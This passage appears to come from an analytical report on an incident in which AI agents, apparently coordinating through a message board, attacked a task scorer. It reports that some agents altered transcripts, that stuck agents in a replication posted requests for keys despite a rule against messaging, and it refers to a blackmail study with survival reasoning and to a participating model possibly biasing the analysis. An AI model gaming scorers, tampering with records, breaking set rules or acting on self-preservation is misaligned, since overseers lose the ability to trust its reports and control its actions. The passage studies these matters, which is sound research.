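Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had nearly all the relevant messages. In a random sample of 100, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a probable source. However, many transcripts were missing short stretches, and agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of them, apparently as small tests.

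Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They checked selected passages themselves and found a number of errors. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators warn that it may have made the agents seem more coordinated or better intentioned than they were. This possible bias matters most for the stories of teamwork and sacrifice, which are also the main evidence for a shared goal.

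An agent's written reasoning is not a reliable record of its motives either. In the blackmail study, sentences about survival had little effect on what agents did, and sentences about helping peers may have had as little effect in this attack. The resampling method from that study could test this, but outsiders have no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers had no access to it either.

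Nobody has rerun the incident without the message board. The closest substitute is an experiment by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026). *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes 70 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Half of them could not finish their task because another agent had received the key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted a request for their key, the first after about a minute. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

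The researchers report a p-value of 0.0003 for this difference, but their test treats the agents as independent. All 35 stuck agents read other agents' posts, so one early request could have prompted several more. The experiment does support the simple explanation that the board began because stuck agents will ask for help if they notice a place to do so. It provides little evidence about whether they would help in return. None of the 233 agents that held keys, across all the runs, opened the board, so they never learned that anyone needed one.

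In another version with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. That version also included a sentence about scoring that the first lacked, so the higher rate does not mean that the rule encouraged posting.

A proper rerun would use OpenAI's models and tasks, with a simulated Hugging Face, and give only some groups a board. If agents without a board attacked at the same rate, their weights and tasks would be enough to explain the attacks. If only agents with a board attacked, researchers could truthfully tell some of them that their own task had already passed. An agent that wanted only to pass would have no reason to keep working on the scorer. One that continued, and helped its teammates more than strangers who made the same request, would be pursuing something beyond its own result.
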